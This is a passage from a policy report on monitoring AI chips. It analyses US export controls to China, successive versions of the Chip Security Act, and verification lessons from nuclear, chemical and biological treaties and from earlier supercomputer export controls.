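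BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from getting around the limit with many small chips, and extended licensing to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400. The control was designed around arithmetic speed, and the H20, the best chip it allowed, did arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed. But it could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it good at running models.

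In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Huawei's shortage of this memory suggests that restricting an input to the chip can be more effective than restricting the finished chip, which is easier to smuggle and has more sellers.

The Biden administration's last major rule, issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped most countries at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with larger allowances for data-centre companies that met security conditions. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s can complete a training run of that size in about 58 days, so the cap would have limited how many such runs a country could do but would not have prevented it from doing one.

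The AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer than anything so far to a worldwide record of AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Many allies disliked having their chip imports capped, and chip companies had warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

The controls on China then became part of trade policy. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the government reversed course, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from such sales, though this payment does not change how much the chips could contribute to dangerous AI.

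In January 2026 BIS moved from generally refusing export licences to reviewing applications case by case for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, although its total processing performance is more than three times the 2022 limit. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller may send China at most half as many of a given product as it sells to American customers. Buyers must also show that they screen their own customers.

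These conditions should produce useful records, because a licence connects a quantity of chips to a buyer. But the buyer's government can also block the sale. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval would fill about 20 clusters of 29,000 chips each.

The export rules show that chips give the United States real influence over who can train large models, and they probably help explain why China has only about a tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022. But China has still obtained computing power through chips redesigned to comply with the rules, smuggling, and renting chips abroad. The rules can limit how much computing power a country has, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not learn from a licence whether the buyer later trained a dangerous model.

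### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep checking on exported chips after the sale. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later with seven cosponsors from both parties. He also drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which would have attached the Act to another bill that year.

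In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the committee's approval of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Only the committee had approved it by then, though some summaries wrongly say that Congress passed it that day. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The Bloomberg report also notes that prosecutors had announced the Supermicro smuggling case a week earlier.

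The text became gentler as it moved along. On 28 June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a new version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's wording from March, which makes it possible to compare all three:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
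| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion | Yes | Yes | Only if Commerce includes it |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The 2025 bill also required Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The list of studies in the June text omits both. Workload verification was the part of the 2025 bill closest to overseeing the training of dual-use foundation models.

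### What the June text would require

Commerce would have 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and their costs, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to finalize them. If the President signed such a law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would begin around the end of 2027. Further assessments would start a year later, and Commerce could take up to two more years to require anything stronger, with a great many chips leaving the factory in the meantime.

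Companies could comply in several ways, and Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- Regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all its chips.
- Signed replies to timed messages from a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

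The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports this flexibility, but if Commerce accepted company statements in most cases, it would again be relying on what owners report, and the law might add very little independent checking. To limit this risk, the text requires the company to keep secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

Rehman, who has no legal training and based the critique on reading the bill, spotted another weakness. The bill requires "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could bring missing servers back for the day. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

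Under the June text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Commerce therefore cannot cite the section as an instruction to require a kill switch. Although the text is often described as banning kill switches, it does not forbid Nvidia to build one, and it leaves the government's other powers in place. It would give a foreign customer worried about remote shutdown some reassurance, but no guarantee.

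Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with rival foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The most useful provision for hardware monitoring allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that companies export. Commerce may also make those involved in designing, selling or shipping the chips supply this information. Such a record would be much better than researchers' current estimates. Rehman wants to make it compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

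The record would still leave out most of the world's AI chips. The June text excludes chips in the United States, where buyers have taken about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022. It would also exclude Huawei's chips, and chips already abroad unless they were exported or transferred again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train any model in an American data centre without the government learning anything about it through the Act.

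### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published three weeks before the committee vote. The group's chief executive, John Neuffer, warned that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips. Opponents have also pointed out that many data centres have little or no internet connection, and asked for NIST to test the technology before Congress requires it.

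Some of this criticism fits the 2025 bill better than the later ones. The June text does not require Commerce to mandate hardware changes for location checks. It allows audits instead of pings and requires Commerce to study costs and feasibility first. The concern about testing at scale was reasonable in March 2026, but the spread of Nvidia's monitoring software has weakened the claim that location checks might be infeasible.

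Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia weakens that claim further. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which he recalled its representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster has nothing in writing and has an interest in the bill as a cosponsor, so his account is evidence of what Nvidia's engineers may think but doesn't prove that the company can do it.

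Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect, so an unlicensed chip would presumably be of little use to its owner. This restriction on use would reopen the argument about remote control that the June text was meant to avoid.

Six other companies, which track international shipments of sensitive technology, support the Act, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argue that it would make American chip companies more competitive, though it could also bring the tracking firms more business. In a letter on Senator Cotton's website, the Act's backers concede that "no tool is foolproof".

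The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the March version, estimates that BIS would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year, a total of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If 1% of a million exported chips failed a check, each of the ten would also have 1,000 cases to investigate.

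The estimate excludes what the mechanisms would cost chip companies. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, with no presumption of approval, so the office doesn't treat an extra licence condition as a new mandate. That reasoning would not apply to chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China objected to the plan, which also involved two other chip measures. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

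The negotiated text of U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that its more than 4,000 pages include new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, identifies the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

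On 9 December 2026 the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers and the President's signature to become law. The June deadlines and exemptions may have changed in the negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the MATCH Act had been softened.

McGuire described two other provisions. One would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, taking back some of the discretion BIS has used since January. The other would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. This could matter more for oversight than location tracking, because a cloud company would need to know who was using its chips as well as where the chips were. The licence would still not reveal what the customer was training.

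### Why these laws say little about safety yet

The recent momentum for legislation has had little to do with dangerous models. Shepardson and Freifeld connect it to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's reported ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. Together with the Supermicro indictment, the reports gave legislators a reason to act regardless of their views on AI risk.

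Members of both parties can support tracking chips to keep them from China, including members who would oppose any new regulation of American AI companies. Huizenga's amendment keeps the two issues separate by exempting chips in the United States. A government that wanted to oversee training in Virginia or Texas would have to win a different argument, against AI companies that are well represented in Washington.

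The coalition's aims could also conflict with safety. Legislators who mainly want the United States to stay ahead may support a rule that slows Chinese developers but oppose it when it slows American ones. The 2025 bill presented security mechanisms as a way to allow more exports to trusted partners. That may be good policy, but it would put more large clusters in more countries, and someone would have to monitor what they were used for.

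No one can yet measure how these laws affect safety, because they have not been in force long enough or aimed directly enough at training. The executive order ended before its regular reports began. California's law has applied for less than a year, New York's has not taken effect, and the Chip Security Act would take about another year to affect any chips. A drop in chip smuggling would show that an export rule works, but showing that hardware monitoring makes dual-use foundation models safer would take more specific evidence. For example, a chip record might reveal a large training run that the developer had not reported, in time for officials to test the model before its release. No government has publicly reported such a case.

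## Nuclear, chemical and biological controls as precedents

Chip laws are too new to show whether monitoring makes anyone safer, but governments have inspected other dual-use technology for decades. Inspectors count nuclear material under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and visit ordinary factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

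### Counting nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises never to acquire them. It also accepts "safeguards", or checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how these checks work. Each state declares where its nuclear material is and how much each site holds. Inspectors then verify the declarations by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation, taking samples for a laboratory and checking that buildings match their declared floor plans. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material.

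A dishonest operator could divert nuclear material by emptying a few containers or taking a little from many. Inspectors look for emptied containers by taking quick measurements of as many as possible, and for small losses by precisely measuring a random sample. For the most sensitive material, they take samples large enough to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

The IAEA fixes two numbers in advance. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that a "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. The "detection time" is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery, and it roughly matches the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards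 for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the cautious assumption behind it, that the state has already built the secret factories it needs and tested the rest of the weapon.

For uranium, the numbers depend on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope U-235 from its natural level of 0.7%.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
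| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | Twelve months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Twelve months |

Baker cites critics who think a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts. Even if they are right, nuclear inspectors have a definite standard, and no government has yet set one for chips.

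The IAEA's safeguards system is small. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* counts 350 inspectors, somewhat more than the 232 Shavit estimated for chips. They spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 they made nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Baker puts the 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. That is not much more than the cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP, which Sastry and colleagues put at $100 million or more.

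### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the treaty's original agreements, inspectors checked the sites that a state had declared and had little power to look for others. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities next to the buildings they had been visiting. According to heise online, one clue was uranium on the clothes of people Iraq had held hostage at nuclear sites.

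Baker attributes the gap to what governments assumed during the negotiations. They expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, doubted that most states could build a complete supply chain, and thought nobody would accept inspectors with the right to go anywhere. But intelligence agencies did not report Iraq's plants, and the technology had become easier to obtain.

The response was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that does so must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and the other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places they don't routinely visit, which can be anywhere in the country, with some qualifications. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles that reveal past work with uranium. According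 to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors made 183 such visits that year, and the notice period is 24 hours or sometimes only two.

Joining the protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA (2025). Even where it applies, the agency takes a long time to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. For 2025 it reached that conclusion about 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

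Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared site under the original agreements. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that went undetected under those agreements. Baker knows of no major failure where the protocol also applied, but only Iran has seriously tested it. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. Iran struggled to explain the particles but denies seeking a weapon. The record is encouraging but thin, and it can't include any programme that a state hid successfully.

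Inspectors rarely find secret sites without help. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. Chip smuggling has so far come to light in a similar way, with prosecutors and journalists exposing the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. A chip agreement that covered only registered data centres would repeat the mistake made with Iraq, because an owner could pass every inspection and still train a model on smuggled chips in an unregistered building. Inspectors would need the right to enter such buildings and outside information about which ones to search.

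### When a state stops cooperating

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that verification is essential, but that enforcement often depends on actors other than the verifying body. The IAEA can only report a violation to member states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond. In North Korea, the first inspections showed that the government had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a nuclear weapon.

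A state can also shut inspectors out. In August 2022, Russia halted American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting both countries' nuclear weapons. It suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

In Iran, war had the same effect. By June 2026 the IAEA had gone almost a year without access to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025, and its director general told the board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there (IAEA, 2026). The material it could not verify included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). If all of it was at 60%, the highest level Iran is known to have produced in quantity, it contained

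440 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter that it aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026, the agency's head said that an interim accord between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, two days after an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

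A chip register would go out of date much faster than Iran's uranium accounts. If a country's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, like recent worldwide sales, inspectors who lost access for a year would end it with records of only about 40% of that stock.

### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

Many chemicals that can be made into weapons are also ordinary industrial products. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts them into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The rules below come from the treaty's Verification Annex.

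| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Rule for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A state may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, for purposes such as research and protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | States declare sites handling over one tonne a year; inspections begin above ten |
| 3 | Phosgene, a gas used in the First World War | Plastics | States declare sites making over 30 tonnes a year; inspections begin above 200 |

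Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that a plant's work matches its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They choose Schedule 3 sites at random, give five days' notice and visit any one site at most twice a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some could switch to making weapons. Private companies have therefore accepted foreign inspectors in their plants, a useful precedent for data centres.

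As Wasil and colleagues explain, the convention also lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. No member has ever requested one, even against Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators worked there under other powers, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council blocked stronger action.

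A government that requests a challenge inspection has to make a public accusation, may reveal how it learned about the site, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The IAEA can start a complementary-access visit itself, which probably helps explain why its inspectors made 183 such visits in a single year. A chip agreement would do better to copy the IAEA's approach, with some visits chosen at random so that an inspection does not imply guilt.

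The Chemical Weapons Convention's protections for secrets would work badly in data centres. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. A sample from a pipe can still reveal what a chemical plant makes, but logging off the computers in a data centre would hide what inspectors had come to check.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but relies on governments to report on themselves. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the treaty's support unit had three full-time staff.

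The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it through Biopreparat, a programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. The programme produced anthrax, smallpox and other agents, some for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large it was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues blame the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification for its failure to stop Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors would at least have given other governments a way to follow up suspicions. But inspections might not have found Biopreparat, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory, and Iraq hid a nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting.

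Governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts began studying possible measures in 1991, and by 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol, which the United States rejected. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a country could still hide serious weapons work at sites it did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was also concerned that the protocol would reveal companies' proprietary information.

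Chip monitoring could fail in the same way as the negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Owners can easily evade audits if they know the dates in advance, while inspections of workloads put trade secrets at risk. Designs like Shavit's are meant to avoid both problems by reporting only whether a training run followed the rules, and the biological weapons negotiators had no comparable method.

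### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

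This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a nuclear-style inspection system would work for data centres. Anyone who proposes one has to show that data centres resemble reactors in the ways that made IAEA inspections work.

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, comes closer to doing so. He asks whether the obstacles to checking large training runs are any worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. On secrecy, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.

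To gauge the cost of inspections, Baker imagines a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist today, in which a violation requires running 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. By his rough count, the IAEA already checks 165,000 seals and other items a year. He estimates that interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He warns that these calculations are very approximate, but they suggest cost would not be the main obstacle.

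Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, which is premise 4. We can't predict from the nuclear record whether they will succeed, but it suggests that governments might accept the resulting inspections if they do.

He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend, and history supports this approach. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. After Iraq, the IAEA quickly began using powers it already had, while powers that needed new ratification took years. Given these precedents, the optional chip record in the Chip Security Act could be valuable even if its first version is weak. Removing workload verification from the bill's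 list of studies looks like a missed opportunity.

### How chips compare

Chips most resemble nuclear material during production. Both are very hard to make, and Baker considers the supply chain for advanced chips more concentrated than the one for uranium. After they leave the factory, chips are much harder to find than nuclear material because they emit no radiation and leave no traceable particles. Under one missile treaty, about 30 monitors lived beside a rival's missile factory and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Baker suggests similar monitoring for chip factories, but an AI chip fits in a briefcase, so monitors would have to check small items too.

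The number of sites is manageable for now. The IAEA checked over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, while Baker cites estimates from a few years ago of 100 to 1,000 large data centres, many of them without advanced AI chips. But lowering the compute threshold would bring in smaller sites.

A more serious difference is that examining a chip doesn't show whether its use is legitimate. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a weapon, since reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% U-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Chemical inspectors can tell sarin from phosgene. An H100 can train a dangerous model one week and serve customers the next without any change to the chip. As with a fermentation tank in a vaccine factory, inspectors have to learn what the owner did with it.

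Technical change is also much faster in AI. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Treaties adapt slowly. The first change to the chemical schedules took effect in 2020, 23 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 730-fold in six years. A chip treaty would need a technical body that could lower the threshold without waiting for every member to ratify the change.

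The nuclear comparison may be weakest on copying. Each new bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium, whereas a trained model can be copied without another training run. As Hatz notes, Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A 90% chance of detection would still let one hidden training run in ten succeed, and the model from that run could reach any number of users. Pathogens are a closer match because they multiply from a small sample, and the biological treaty is the least encouraging of the three precedents.

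Rivals also need a reason to agree. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it appeared to preserve the American lead. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped persuade both countries to negotiate, and the treaty that followed let them keep their weapons while limiting the number of new nuclear powers. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

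The nuclear powers also volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants, which eased other states' fears of a competitive disadvantage. The June text of the Chip Security Act provides for tracking exported chips but exempts those in the United States. That may be reasonable for an export control, but China would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while American ones stayed closed.

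## Earlier controls on computers, machine tools and encryption

AI chips are commercial products, so older controls on computers, machine tools and encryption are a closer precedent than controls on uranium or nerve agents. From the 1980s, the United States and its allies limited who could buy powerful computers, and sometimes supervised what the buyers did with them. Japanese companies sell machine tools that lock when someone moves them. In 1993, the US government tried to persuade people to buy encrypted telephones whose calls it could decode.

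### Performance limits on computers

The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of the machines, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Both worried that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), the two governments planned to consult each other before either exported a supercomputer to a country of concern, such as one outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

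American rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The first two limits in the table defined a supercomputer. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the later limits are for the third tier, which included about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Background |
|---|---|---|
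| By 1991 | 195 | Definition shared with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A study expected machines of 7,000 to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Faster mass-market processors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Faster mass-market processors |
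| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Makers expected to sell machines of 26,000 widely by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton wanted to end the controls altogether |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors reached this speed |

The limit rose about 970-fold in eleven years, or 1.9-fold a year. By 2006 the US government had also replaced the unit for the limit, according to *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

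### Why the limits kept rising

Ordinary computers kept reaching the speeds set as export limits. By 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them to advances in the technology.

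The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a government-commissioned Stanford study. It concluded that trying to control machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become increasingly ineffective. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox objected to this conclusion in *High Performance Computers* (1999), saying that the study lacked empirical evidence and that nobody had estimated what resources effective control would take.

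Officials set the limits on computer exports more by the market than by the danger. The law required the president to assess every military use that a higher limit would allow, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report justifying the limit of 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of May 2000 added that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next products instead of actual sales. Computers could still help to design weapons after they became common. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of just 958 MTOPS.

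### Safeguards at the buyer's site

The government could attach up to 36 conditions to a licence. The Cox Committee lists daily inspection of the computer's usage logs, quarterly audits by an independent consultant and a ban on resale without permission. Some buyers also had to accept inspections at short notice or remote electronic monitoring. In the strictest arrangements, the manufacturer's American technicians ran the machine in a separate, secure facility, and the buyer received only the results.

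India wanted to buy its first supercomputer from the United States to forecast the monsoon, but American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that negotiators had reached a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock. The following October, India settled for a less powerful Cray than it had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine remained under direct US security until 1994, Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray*.

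The restrictions had some effect. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites an Indian newspaper's complaint that scientists could not use the computer for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles. This is rare evidence that limits on what a buyer could compute worked, though they covered a single, guarded machine.

Cray built a $10 million computer for a second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science, but officials in Washington argued for two years about safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. India had meanwhile spent about the same amount developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray and cost $350,000. India had sold the Param to 14 buyers, including two Russian research institutes.

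If the comparison refers to theoretical speed, it overstates the Param's advantage. By the Cox Committee's figures, well-tuned programs reached 80 to 90% of a Cray's theoretical speed but only 10 to 20% of a parallel machine's. In practice, the Param would have been about three to seven times as fast as the Cray, and only on problems that its users could divide into parts. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought the outcome vindicated the policy because India had been forced to build its own machine. But this also meant that the United States had no say over how India used it.

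### Early designs for built-in monitoring

Engineers were working on technical safeguards by 1994, and several resemble current proposals for AI chips. The Cox Committee describes four:

- An operating system that would run only approved programs.
- A sealed recorder inside the computer, like an aircraft's black box, for later audits.
- Software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times.
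- Programs to search huge activity logs for the few events worth investigating.

The recorder resembles Shavit's log of snapshots, and the software that needs regular updates resembles an operating licence for a chip. Engineers expected to begin testing within two years, but nobody had shown that any of the four was cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat.

In 2000, the experts GAO consulted raised objections to remote monitoring that are still familiar. They said that it needed the buyer's cooperation, that it might drive foreign customers away, and that an owner left alone with the device could tamper with it unnoticed. They also said that monitoring a computer's operation could not show what the computer was being used for. Later work on power readings and training transcripts has weakened this last objection, at least in the laboratory.

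### Checks after delivery

A law of November 1997 required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that companies exported to the third tier. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
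| Total | 390 | 104 |

China refused all visits to check imported computers until June 1998. According to the Cox Committee, the agreement reached that month let China decide whether a visit took place, required a Chinese ministry to carry it out, and ruled out checks more than six months after a computer arrived. Elsewhere, inspectors completed about half of the required checks. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700, although some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need controls.

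Inspectors recorded the serial number, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of military work. All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished check found that a distributor might have sold two computers to a military user. The inspectors had no special training in computers and could do little more than confirm a machine's location. The machine's internal records could show how the owner used it, but reviewing them was expensive and intrusive and required expert analysis. In January 2004, GAO still reported that checks after shipment gave only "limited assurance" of proper use.

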